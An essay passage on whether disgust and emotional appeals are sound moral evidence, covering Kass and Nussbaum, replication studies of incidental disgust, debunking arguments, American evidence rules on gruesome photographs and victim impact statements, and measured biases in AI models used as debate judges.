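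That risk is smaller when the opponent points out that both wordings describe the same outcome, for example by saying "Saving 200 means letting 400 die." A competing slogan just pushes the judge the other way. Since a debater may find that the slogan works better, the organisers could supply both wordings themselves, or give each wording to half of a panel and compare the verdicts.

### Framing in AI models

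AI judges can show framing effects that people don't. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several language models with American participants. In dilemmas where acting would do more good but break a moral rule, the models had a stronger preference for inaction than the participants did.

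Cheung and colleagues then varied whether answering yes meant acting or refraining from action. Most of the models leaned towards answering no in either case, but the human participants did not. A model with this bias might advise someone against reporting a colleague's fraud, but also advise against keeping quiet if the person asked about that instead. The researchers also found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

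These models date from 2024, and later ones may behave differently, and may differ from one another as they did over Rokia. The bias towards no would matter a great deal in a debate, because it would favour whichever side the organisers had assigned to defend that answer. Developers can easily check for it by asking each question in two opposite forms. If the model answers no both times, at least one answer is wrong, though the check can't show which. Asking the judge to choose between two stated positions would avoid the yes-or-no form, but the order of the positions could then act as a frame.

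## Repugnance at cloning and the standing of disgust

Framing effects cast doubt on particular moral intuitions, but some philosophers distrust a whole emotion, disgust. People feel it towards rotten meat and also towards some acts they think immoral. The best-known defence of disgust as a moral guide concerns human cloning.

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. President Clinton asked a national commission to report on human cloning within ninety days, and Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist who had turned to ethics, testified against human cloning. He published his case in The New Republic that June and later expanded it for a law review. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) says that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He concedes that revulsion is not an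 argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though he adds that this isn't always an improvement.

Kass asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape or murder. He thinks people who can't fully justify their revulsion are not wrong to feel it. He is more suspicious of those who explain the horror away, for instance by objecting to incest only because inbreeding carries genetic risks. He puts cloning in the same category, arguing that people recoil from it because they immediately feel that it violates things they rightly hold dear, not because it is new.

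Kass treats widespread revulsion as prima facie evidence that something is wrong, though he does not claim it is always right. He puts the whole burden of argument on those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

He also thinks people can state part of this wisdom, and much of his essay tries to do so. He argues that cloning would be an unethical experiment on a child who couldn't consent, and a dangerous one, since Dolly's makers transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one lamb. The child would have the same genetic make-up as an earlier person, and people would always compare their lives. In his view, cloning would also turn having children into manufacturing them, and would give parents a kind of despotic control over who their child is.

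A reader can assess all these reasons without feeling repugnance. The first would weaken if the technique became safe, and the second depends partly on how the parents behave. If repugnance is evidence in its own right, it has to add to the support these reasons give the conclusion, or show that they are stronger than they seem.

A friend of Kass's proposed, in effect, a variation test. The friend asked whether Kass would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural if people had always reproduced that way and an inventor now offered sex as a new technique for making children more varied. Kass replied that there could be no human life without sex, because only sexual animals look outward for a partner, and human love and sociability grow from that. His reply gives a reason why sex matters, but leaves open whether people in the imaginary world would find sex as repugnant as he finds cloning.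 If they would, familiarity may explain more of the reaction than he allows.

### Nussbaum's case against disgust

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of *Hiding from Humanity*, Nussbaum (2004) answers Kass's examples one at a time. Rape and murder harm people who haven't consented. So does father-daughter incest, since a child can't consent, and sex with animals usually causes them pain. Eating human flesh requires either killing someone or mutilating a corpse. Only mutilating a corpse falls outside John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others, and Nussbaum thinks people should debate that case rather than assume their repugnance is wise. She also points out that adult incest doesn't reliably disgust people, since audiences find the love of the twins Siegmund and Sieglinde in Wagner's *Die Walküre* seductive.

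Her main objection is a dilemma. Many people once felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples and the novels of James Joyce. If Kass says this disgust was wise, his view is monstrous. If he says it was mistaken, he needs a way to tell good disgust from bad, and he doesn't offer one.

Nussbaum also thinks disgust is a bad guide because of what it is about. She draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that disgust centres on contamination. People who sniffed the same smell from two vials usually liked it when told it was cheese and hated it when told it was faeces. They refused to eat sterilised cockroaches, or fudge shaped like dog droppings, though they knew both were harmless. Nussbaum infers that disgust expresses a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies, and that people relieve this anxiety by projecting sliminess and stench onto some other group.

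Her historical examples show where this can lead. German propagandists described Jews as soft, sticky and womanlike, in contrast to the hard, clean body of the German man, and Hitler compared a Jew to a maggot in a rotting body. In Colorado, campaigners for Amendment 2, a 1992 measure against legal protections for gay people, handed out pamphlets claiming that gay men ate faeces and drank blood. During the 2002 riots in Gujarat, India, pamphlets presented Muslims as hypersexual animals polluting the nation, and mobs raped Muslim women and burned them alive.

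Nussbaum thinks indignation, unlike disgust, is a proper basis for law because it involves a claim that someone has done wrongful harm, and other people can check whether the harm happened, who caused it and how serious it was. By contrast, someone who isn't disgusted by bats can't be given a reason to be. One can only describe the bat's wet mouth and rodent-like body and hope the person reacts. She also said in *Interview with Martha Nussbaum* (The Nation, 2010) that no emotion, not even compassion, should be trusted without comparing it with moral principles.

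This contrast is real but overstated. The Colorado pamphlets made factual claims, and a voter who learned that they were false might have felt less disgust. The people sniffing cheese also changed their reaction when given different information. The cockroach and fudge examples suggest that people often remain disgusted after such corrections. Disgust may therefore respond to reasons less than indignation does, but it does respond to some. Indignation has also harmed people. Lynch mobs in the American South were often furious about crimes that nobody had committed.

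### Defences of a narrower role

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whom Nussbaum discusses, defends a more limited use of disgust than Kass does. He thinks judges and juries can consult it to recognise which murderers are especially vile, but he doesn't use it to decide whether harmless conduct should be a crime. He also thinks progressives could turn disgust against cruelty instead of leaving it to conservatives. Nussbaum replies that anger at an act is compatible with hoping that the offender will reform, whereas disgust spreads from the act to the offender and makes others want that person out of sight. It may then spread to a whole group, as when disgust at terrorists becomes disgust at Muslims.

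In *The Good and the Gross* (2013), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias argues against objections like Nussbaum's on the grounds that they would discredit most other sources of moral judgment as well. Wrongdoing can spread as people copy one another, and she also thinks moral disgust protects against this social contagion much as physical disgust protects against germs. Victor Kumar's *Foul Behavior* (2017) defends the related view that disgust is a fitting response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation because they pollute relationships by destroying trust.

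These proposals supply what Kass's argument lacked, a feature that would make disgust fitting, but they do little to support his case. A cloned child doesn't cheat anyone, so a defender of the ban would have to show that cloning damages trust or spreads some vice.

In *Yuck!* (2011), Daniel Kelly argues that disgust has no moral authority even in such cases. He thinks it combines two evolved defences, one that makes people spit out poisons and another that keeps them away from parasites and disease. Missing a real infection could kill, while avoiding a harmless object did little harm, so disgust evolved to produce many false alarms. Human groups later used it to enforce their norms and mark off outsiders, which it had not evolved to do. If Kelly is right, a feeling suited to avoiding germs now makes outsiders seem tainted, whatever they have done. Plakias and Kumar could reply that an emotion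 can acquire a new use and do it well, and that whether disgust fits cheating depends on what cheating is like, not on why disgust evolved.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

In 2008, Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported that disgust from one source can make people judge an unrelated act more harshly. In four experiments, they exposed people to a bad smell, had them work in a filthy room, asked them to recall something disgusting, or showed them a disgusting film clip. Each method seemed to have this effect, though in three of the experiments it depended on how much attention people paid to their own bodily sensations.

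Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. They distinguish three claims: that immoral acts can cause disgust, that disgust can make people condemn more harshly what they already think is wrong, and that disgust alone can make people condemn a harmless act. The studies tested the second claim. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11), and it vanished (d = −0.01) when they corrected for publication bias. They regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the studies had confounds.

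The effect of disgust on moral judgment had seemed strongest for smells and tastes. The most striking result came from a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine and colleagues with only 57 people. Those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged six acts, such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog, much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22). *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported 11 attempts to repeat the experiment, with 1,137 people in total.

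| Drink | Mean wrongness (0 to 100), all participants | Estimated mean among those who hadn't guessed the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter tonic | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Water | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Sweet punch | 71.3 | 72.2 |

When Ghelfi and colleagues combined the results of the 11 studies, they found no significant difference between the tonic and either water or punch. A more sensitive analysis found that people who drank the tonic were slightly harsher than people who drank water, especially if they hadn't guessed the purpose of the study. But fruit punch, which isn't disgusting, had almost the same effect as the tonic. If there is an effect at all, it may come from drinking anything with a flavour. The original study had also suggested that conservatives were more susceptible. The combined results showed no sign of this, but only 142 conservatives could be included in that comparison.

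The claim that immoral acts can cause disgust is better supported. People often report disgust at violations of sexual or food taboos, and people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". Landy and Goodwin warn that this evidence is imperfect because "disgusted" can also mean angry in everyday English.

People who are easily disgusted also tend to make harsher moral judgments, but that doesn't show which causes which. Disgust doesn't seem to be special in this respect, either. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating moral disgust*, found that people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling tend to make more extreme judgments of many kinds, not only moral ones.

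So there is little reason to worry that a judge in a smelly room will condemn cloning more harshly. But these experiments don't test disgust at the act itself, which is what Kass was defending and what a debater would try to arouse. They neither support him nor show that such disgust is harmless.

### Certain, but unable to say why

Kass thinks people can be right to condemn an act even when they can't explain why. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy studied this kind of unexplained condemnation by interviewing students, and reported the results in 2000. In one story they used, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned them, often citing inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled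 these out, many students ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, a response Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

Haidt (2001) used such cases to support his theory that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions. As Landy and Goodwin explain the theory, a person feels a flash of revulsion at incest and knows that it is wrong, and any reasoning comes afterwards to justify that judgment. Kass could accept this account and still say that the revulsion expresses wisdom.

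Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged the evidence itself in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Many participants didn't believe the story's assurance that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that breaking a norm against incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers took these reasons into account, hardly anyone condemned the act without one. Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since replied that people don't apply such reasons consistently to other cases, so some of the reasons may still be afterthoughts.

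Even a participant who accepts the happy ending can have a good reason to condemn the siblings, because they couldn't have known how things would turn out. A drunk driver who gets home safely was still wrong to drive. The interviewer's questions obscured this reason because they were all about what had happened, not what might have happened. A skilled debater could do the same to a judge by stipulating that a cloned child will be healthy and happy, then treating any remaining unease as irrational. If the judge runs out of answers after 15 minutes, that is some evidence of the debaters' skill but may be little evidence about cloning.

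### Debunking arguments

Kelly's case against disgust is a debunking argument. The philosopher Guy Kahane gives the general form of such arguments, which for a moral belief runs roughly as follows:

1. Some process explains why a person believes that an act is wrong.
2. That process does not track whether such acts are wrong.
3. So the belief is not justified, unless something else supports it.

The belief could be true even if the conclusion is correct. Step 1 is not enough by itself, since fear of snakes probably evolved and many snakes are dangerous. Kelly takes the process to be a disease-avoidance system that groups use to enforce their norms, and step 2 is the claim that such a system does not tend to pick out wrong acts.

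Singer and Greene apply this kind of argument to a much larger group of intuitions. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley, but not of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene calls the first judgment characteristically consequentialist, because weighing the outcomes easily justifies it. He calls the second characteristically deontological, because it fits theories on which some ways of treating people are wrong even when they produce the best outcome. He concluded that emotional processes drive deontological judgments and more deliberate processes drive consequentialist ones.

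Singer suggested an evolutionary reason. For most of human history, people could harm one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence. He sees no moral difference between killing in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing in a way that became possible only two hundred years ago. He and Greene conclude that we should distrust the intuition about the footbridge and keep the one about the trolley.

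Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, first rejects some quick arguments for dismissing emotional intuitions. An intuition isn't unreliable just because it is emotional, since many philosophers, including perceptual theorists, think emotions help people see what matters. Calling an emotion an unreliable shortcut to the moral truth requires already knowing what that truth is. And an evolutionary origin can't count against only non-consequentialist intuitions, since evolution presumably shaped consequentialist ones too.

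He then sets out what he takes to be Singer and Greene's best argument. On this argument, the emotions behind deontological intuitions respond to whether harm is "up close and personal", which is morally irrelevant, so these intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Berker doubts that closeness is what people respond to. Kamm describes a case in which five people in a trolley's path are sitting on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will then crush a bystander. This is about as personal as shoving a man off a bridge, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has accepted that his first attempt to define "personal" harm failed. Until someone identifies the feature that produces the intuitions, nobody can say whether that feature is morally irrelevant.

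Even if deontological intuitions do respond to something irrelevant, consequentialist ones may be no better. A deontologist can object that they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person and not just an amount of well-being to add to a total. The two sides are then disagreeing about ethics again. Berker's most important point is that the argument doesn't need the brain scans. It is just as strong without the word "emotional", because it depends entirely on the claim that closeness doesn't matter, which is a moral intuition that brain scans can't confirm.

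Greene answers in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He agrees that science needs a moral premise, but says the premise can be one everybody already accepts. If research shows that juries respond to a defendant's race, the conclusion that they sometimes judge badly is new and important, even though it relies on the obvious premise that race shouldn't matter. He also argues that quick emotional reactions are likely to fail on problems that neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared us for.

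Greene seems right that experiments can usefully show what people are responding to, which people often can't tell by introspection. But these are variation tests, and they would be just as informative without a brain scan. Even Berker allows that neuroscience can suggest which features to test. The premise about race is much less controversial than the premise about closeness. Greene's other argument might seem to count against Kass, since nothing prepared people for cloning, but it would also count against anyone who felt sure that cloning was fine.

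The same gap appears in the argument against disgust. Step 2 assumes that being contaminating, or reminding people of their animal bodies, has nothing to do with being wrong. Almost everyone now accepts this assumption about mixed-race marriage, but Kass rejects it for cloning, which he describes as a "pollution and perversion" of human procreation. A critic who asserts the assumption without argument begs the question, and Kass does too if his only evidence of pollution is that people feel revolted.

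### Disgust at cruelty

If disgust were worthless as moral evidence, it would be worthless even when people feel it at cruelty. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a prison may deny toilets and washing to a prisoner who refuses to answer questions. The debater who opposes this describes the cell, and the description disgusts the judge.

The legal theorist William Miller, whose work Kahan builds on, thinks that people can't oppose cruelty properly without such disgust. Nussbaum answers that disgust is too unreliable a sign of cruelty, because many disgusting things are harmless and many societies have enjoyed being cruel. She also cites Rozin's observation that in prisons and concentration camps, people who can't wash or use a toilet soon seem subhuman to others, which makes them easier to torture or kill. A description of these conditions could therefore turn the judge against either the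 guards or the prisoners.

But a rule that removed everything disgusting from the debate would also remove part of the injury. In 1995 a federal court in Massachusetts found that the overflowing chemical toilets at Bridgewater State Prison violated the prisoners' right to be free from cruel and unusual punishment. Nussbaum accepts such cases, because there the disgust is something that the prisoners suffer. What she rejects is using an onlooker's disgust to decide whether an act is wrong. (American courts have to draw a similar line when prosecutors show juries photographs of wounds.)

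A judge can test whether the onlooker's disgust is a reaction to cruelty or to filth by varying the scene. The judge can first imagine the cruelty without the filth, in a spotless white cell where the lights never go off and nobody speaks to the prisoner for months. The judge can then imagine filth without cruelty, as when a nurse cleans a patient who has soiled the bed. A judge who recoils only from the dirty scenes is reacting to dirt. If the judge recoils from both cells but not from the nurse's work, the reaction is to the cruelty, and the story about germs gives no reason to dismiss it.

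Nussbaum could say that such a reaction is really indignation, which people call disgust because English has no stronger word for anger. That may be true, and it would save her view that disgust should have no authority. But the view would be hard to apply, because a judge who feels sick at what the guards are doing can't easily tell whether the feeling is disgust or indignation. A rule excluding disgust would then also exclude some of the indignation she wants to keep.

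A more workable approach is to ask what the reaction is about. In the prison, the judge can point to what the guards are doing to someone who can't get away, which counts against the guards whether or not the judge feels sick. With the corpse or the clone, the judge may not yet have a wrong to point to. The disgust is then a reason to look for one that the debaters have missed, but Kass's rule would go further and require the other side to prove that there is none. That burden could decide a short debate, and a few generations ago it would have fallen on anyone defending a mixed-race marriage.

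## Gruesome photographs and victim statements in American courts

In a murder trial, the judge often has to decide whether the jury may see photographs of the body. American courts have been testing ways to handle this kind of emotional evidence for generations. The main rule in federal courts is Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. Justia's *Rule 403* gives the current wording, under which a court may exclude relevant evidence if a danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less likely, and its probative value is how much it helps to prove that fact. Because the danger must *substantially* outweigh the value, a judge who thinks they are about equal should let the evidence in.

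Evidence can be damaging without being unfair. Otherwise, the treatise chapter *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, courts would have to exclude confessions. The committee that drafted Rule 403 defined unfair prejudice as an "undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", and added that this basis is commonly, but not always, emotional.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) concerned a basis for a verdict that need not involve emotion. Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight in which someone fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault and with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. His earlier crime was an assault that had seriously injured someone. He offered to admit that he was a felon so that the jury wouldn't hear what he had done. The prosecutor refused the offer, and the trial judge allowed this. The jury convicted him on all counts.

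The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the trial judge should have kept the details out. Jurors might have reasoned that a man who had committed one assault had probably committed another, or that he belonged in prison anyway. The Court accepted that a criminal record can be relevant, but the law excludes it because jurors tend to give it too much weight. Even a calm juror could make this mistake, so keeping jurors calm would not be enough to prevent unfair prejudice.

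The Court also said that a trial judge, when weighing a piece of evidence, should compare it with the available substitutes rather than look at it alone. The Court reasoned that if judges looked at each piece alone, a lawyer could always offer the most inflammatory version that was still relevant, and would risk nothing worse than having to fall back on a milder one.

Prosecutors may still usually prove a crime with evidence of their own choosing, even if the defendant offers to admit what an upsetting exhibit would prove. As the Court wrote, "A syllogism is not a story." Jurors can find it hard to send someone to prison, and concrete evidence helps them see why a guilty verdict would be morally reasonable. They may also suspect that a lawyer who leaves a gap in the story is hiding something. Old Chief won because his status as a felon was not part of the story of the fight.

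### Applying the rule to one photograph

Suppose a man admits stabbing his brother but says it was in self-defence. The prosecutor offers a colour autopsy photograph showing three wounds in the brother's back. Under *Old Chief*, the trial judge would reason roughly as follows:

1. The photograph is relevant, because wounds in the back make self-defence less likely. It would still be relevant if the defendant conceded where the wounds were.
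2. It also carries a danger. A horrified juror may want someone to pay for the death and stop asking whether the prosecutor has disproved self-defence.
3. There are substitutes, such as a pathologist's testimony, a diagram of the body or a black-and-white print.
4. If a substitute proves the position of the wounds about as well with less danger, the photograph adds little, and the trial judge discounts its probative value.
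5. The trial judge excludes the photograph only if the danger substantially outweighs this discounted value.

The drafting committee's notes, reprinted in Justia's *2013 US Code*, also tell trial judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would reduce the danger.

The answer depends on what the two sides dispute. In this case the photograph would probably be admissible, because it bears directly on self-defence. If the defendant instead claimed to have been in another city, the wounds would be almost no evidence of who held the knife, but the picture would be just as horrible. The judge might still admit one photograph as part of the story. A further one is harder to justify. Crushendo's study aid *FRE 403 Excluding the Prejudicial, Confusing* gives the example of a fifteenth graphic autopsy photograph when nobody disputes the cause of death.

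Substitutes for gruesome photographs also have limitations. In *3D printed skulls in court*, researchers asked lawyers about showing juries a printed model of a victim's skull. Several prosecutors thought it could be less upsetting than a photograph because it has no blood or soft tissue, but it therefore can't show soft-tissue injuries. Some lawyers thought the prints looked like toys, and others found them disturbing.

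The trial judge has no measurement of either side of the weighing, so it is less precise than it looks. The judge has to guess how much a photograph will sway jurors.

### Colour and black and white

The psychologist Jessica Salerno tested one such guess. In an online experiment reported in *Seeing red* (2017), she gave 193 adults the evidence from a murder trial. All read descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw photographs that weren't gruesome. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw gruesome photographs in colour, and a third saw the same gruesome photographs in black and white.

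ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017) reports that people who saw gruesome colour photographs were 2.5 times more likely to convict than those who saw no gruesome photographs. Gruesome black-and-white photographs made no difference. Salerno's analysis suggests that the colour photographs raised convictions by causing disgust, especially among people more aware of their bodily sensations.

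The experiment is small, with about 64 people in each group, so the true effect could be much smaller than the reported one. Bodily awareness also seemed to matter in the early studies of bad smells and filthy rooms, and that research mostly failed to hold up. Unlike the smells and rooms, Salerno's photographs showed the crime that people were judging. But in a Dutch eye-tracking experiment, gruesome photographs caused more disgust in black and white than in colour. A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that gruesome photographs affected verdicts more when the comparison group had seen no pictures, so part of the effect may come from having pictures rather than from the gore.

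If Salerno's result holds, a rule can sometimes keep the information in a piece of evidence while reducing the arousal it causes. A black-and-white print still shows the number, location and size of the wounds. In *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts*, the journalist Tom Jacobs concludes that courts could show juries only black-and-white pictures. The defence lawyer in a capital case from Baltimore applied the same idea to a family's statement. He feared the effect of live witnesses, so at his request the prosecutor read the statement to the jury instead of calling the relatives to testify.

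This kind of rule is attractive because a court can adopt it without deciding whether disgust is ever good moral evidence. But it works only where the upsetting feature can be removed without losing the informative one. Colour may distinguish a fresh bruise from an old one, for example, in which case a black-and-white print removes evidence as well as disgust.

A higher conviction rate also doesn't prove that the extra convictions were mistakes. If the defendant was guilty, disgust led more people to the right answer. But everyone in the experiment had already read about the injuries, and the colour of the blood doesn't indicate who caused them, so it is hard to see how it could have given anyone a good reason to convict.

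Black-and-white prints would also not stop jurors from responding differently to victims of different races. *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* reports that photographs of a dead woman's body increased White participants' guilty verdicts when she was White or Latina but not when she was Black.

### Telling jurors to disregard what they have seen

If jurors have seen or heard something improper, the judge can tell them to ignore it or to use it for only one purpose. Courts ask jurors to set their emotions aside, but research suggests they can't always do so (Bean, 2020, *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*).

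At Old Chief's own trial, the judge told the jury not to treat his earlier conviction as evidence of guilt, and to consider it only in deciding whether to believe him as a witness, though he never testified. One charge was that he had possessed a gun as a felon, so jurors who followed the instruction literally would have had to acquit him of it, as the Supreme Court pointed out. They found him guilty. They were right not to take the instruction literally, but the verdict shows how little an instruction may control what jurors do with a fact they know.

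Experiments have had similar results. Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies in 2006 and found that inadmissible evidence still affected verdicts after jurors were told to disregard it, although the instruction worked better when the judge gave a reason. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors set aside a taped confession when the judge excluded it as barely audible, but were much less willing to do so when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. They seem to have cared more about whether the confession was reliable than whether it was legally admissible.

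A juror who thinks horror at a killing is entirely appropriate is unlikely to set it aside when asked. Screening the evidence beforehand is safer, and a jury trial makes this possible because the judge rules on the photograph and twelve other people decide the case.

### Grief as a distraction

The law lists what a prosecutor must prove to convict someone of murder, so it is fairly clear which grounds for a verdict are improper. It is much less clear which grounds are improper when a jury decides whether a convicted murderer should die. The Supreme Court has given opposite answers on whether such a jury may hear about the grief of the victim's family.

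The U.S. Supreme Court case *Booth v. Maryland* (1987) arose from a robbery in Baltimore in which John Booth and an accomplice killed Irvin and Rose Bronstein, an elderly couple who were Booth's neighbours. At sentencing, the jury heard a victim impact statement, a report of how the crime had affected the family. According to the statement, the Bronsteins' son, who had found their bodies at four in the afternoon, now woke at four every morning. Their daughter couldn't look at a kitchen knife without thinking of the murders. The jury sentenced Booth to death for killing Mr Bronstein.

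The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the statement violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Lewis Powell argued that the sentence should depend on the defendant and the circumstances of the crime. A murderer often knows nothing about the victim's family, so their suffering may have no bearing on how blameworthy he is. Some victims leave no family, and some families grieve just as deeply but describe it less well, so it would be arbitrary for a death sentence to depend on how eloquent the victim's children were.

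Powell also thought that the defence couldn't answer such evidence fairly. A lawyer can hardly cross-examine a son about whether he really sleeps so badly. If the state praised the victim, the defence would be entitled to respond with criticism, and the hearing would turn into an argument about the victim's character.

Justice Byron White, dissenting, compared two drivers who recklessly run a red light. One kills a pedestrian, and the other does not, only because nobody is crossing. They are equally careless, but most people think the first deserves more punishment. White saw no reason why harm should count there but not in a murder case.

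### Grief as information

Four years later the Court reversed itself, by six votes to three, in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). Pervis Payne had stabbed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, Lacie, to death. Charisse's three-year-old son, Nicholas, was wounded but survived. At sentencing, four witnesses spoke for Payne, including his parents and a girlfriend who said he had been like a father to her children. The state called Nicholas's grandmother, who said that he cried for his mother and didn't seem to understand why she didn't come home.

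Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that this was information about the harm Payne had done, which courts had always considered in sentencing. He thought the earlier rule had unfairly favoured defendants, who could present almost anything on their own behalf while the victim remained a "faceless stranger". A state may therefore let the jury hear such evidence, but doesn't have to. A defendant can appeal if the evidence is so inflammatory that it makes the hearing fundamentally unfair. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that the grandmother's brief answer had moved the jurors, but thought it could hardly have inflamed them more than the facts of the stabbing had.

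The justices disagreed mainly about foreseeability. Justice David Souter argued that every murderer knows his victim is a unique person who probably has people close to them, so he chooses to risk harming those people even if he doesn't know their names. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that every juror knows this too. He argued that if the testimony shows only what the murderer could have foreseen, it gives jurors no new information and serves only to divert them from the defendant and the crime.

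Stevens's reply resembles Brady's view that a feeling adds no evidence once a person understands the facts behind it. But a juror can know that murder victims leave mourners and still have little grasp of what that means, just as a donor can read that millions are hungry and feel nothing. The grandmother's answer could supply that understanding. It is less clear that her answer could help with the jury's task of deciding whether Payne was among the murderers who deserve death. Grief follows almost every murder, so if her testimony showed only that, it didn't distinguish him from other murderers. If it showed that his victims were unusually loved, relying on it made his sentence depend on whom he happened to kill. Rehnquist answered that the evidence is meant to balance what the defence witnesses say, not to compare victims. Stevens objected that the victim isn't on trial and that criminal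 procedure deliberately favours the defendant.

The two sides could agree on Rule 403's definition of unfair prejudice and still disagree about the grandmother's testimony, because they disagreed about whether harm affects what a murderer deserves. That is a moral question, and a rule against improper grounds can't settle it.

*Payne* left in place the part of the earlier ruling that bars a victim's family from telling a capital jury what they think of the crime or the defendant, or which sentence they want. The Court confirmed this in 2016 in *Bosse v. Oklahoma*. This rule is easier to apply than a limit on emotional intensity, because a trial judge can recognise a recommendation from its content. But it is also easy to come close to a recommendation without making one. Payne's prosecutor told the jurors that Nicholas would one day want to know what kind of justice was done, and that their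 verdict would give him the answer.

### Which feelings belong in the hearing

The legal scholar Susan Bandes criticised *Payne* in *Empathy, Narrative, and Victim Impact Statements* (1996). She objected that these statements arouse the wrong emotions for the setting, including hatred, a desire for undirected vengeance, and even bigotry. She did not argue that courts should exclude emotion altogether, which she thought impossible. Most jurors already sympathise with a murdered woman and her child, but find it much harder to see the man who killed them as a human being, and a statement from the family may stop them from trying. On this view, hearing one story from each side doesn't make a hearing fair, because jurors begin with far more sympathy for the victims.

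Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, defends victim statements. He argues that they tell the court about harm it would otherwise underestimate, and that victims and the public find sentencing fairer when victims can speak. He also doubts that the statements make sentences much harsher. The fairness argument supports letting a family speak, but not necessarily to the jury before it chooses a sentence, since the court could hear the family afterward.

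The experimental evidence is mixed. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* reviews studies in which statements describing any harm led to harsher sentences than no statement did. In one study, describing severe harm led to more death sentences only among people who already favoured the death penalty. Janice Nadler and Mary Rose found that people gave harsher sentences after hearing about severe emotional harm than about mild harm, but hearing about severe harm made no difference compared with hearing nothing about emotional harm. Perhaps people assume that a victim is devastated unless told otherwise. That would support Stevens's claim that jurors already know about grief, and also Powell's worry, since a defendant could get a lighter sentence if the victim's family seemed to be coping.

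### Sympathy for victims in AI models

Some people have proposed using AI models to help judges notice their biases in sentencing. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models share the human tendency to regard victims as better people. The study gave five models released in 2025 a story about Lucia, a student who lets a classmate use her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but every model rated her character higher when the classmate broke the iPad. The increase ranged from 0.5 points on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 0.5 for people in an earlier experiment.

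Each model usually answered each version only ten times, and newer models may behave differently. A second scenario, about a sexual assault, is hard to interpret because some models refused to answer and two gave the woman the highest possible rating even when nothing had happened to her. Liu also measured only the models' ratings of the victim, whereas Powell's concern was that a defendant's punishment might depend on how good his victim seemed. To test for that, an experimenter would have to keep the crime the same, vary the victim's character and ask the model to choose a punishment.

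## Written rules for AI systems that appeal to emotion

Nobody can check every message from a chatbot that talks to millions of people the way a trial judge can check a photograph before the jury sees it. Developers therefore write general rules in advance and train their models to follow them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules a constitution. The constitution's main author, Amanda Askell, asked with Irving in 2019 whether debaters should stick to calm statements.

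*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) allows Claude to change what people believe or do by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving good arguments, and "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant". It forbids "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", and defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency.

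The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that the idea of bypassing reason doesn't by itself tell us much about which emotional appeals are manipulative. If every appeal to feeling bypasses reason, then asking a bully to imagine being bullied is manipulative, which is hard to believe. If only some appeals do, we still need to know which. The constitution has to rely mostly on the words "accurate" and "relevant" to distinguish them.

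### Accurate and relevant

Suppose two AI systems debate whether the law should let people sell a kidney. The debater opposing legal sales tells the true story of a labourer who sold a kidney to clear a debt. His wound became infected, he could no longer lift heavy loads, and he ended up deeper in debt.

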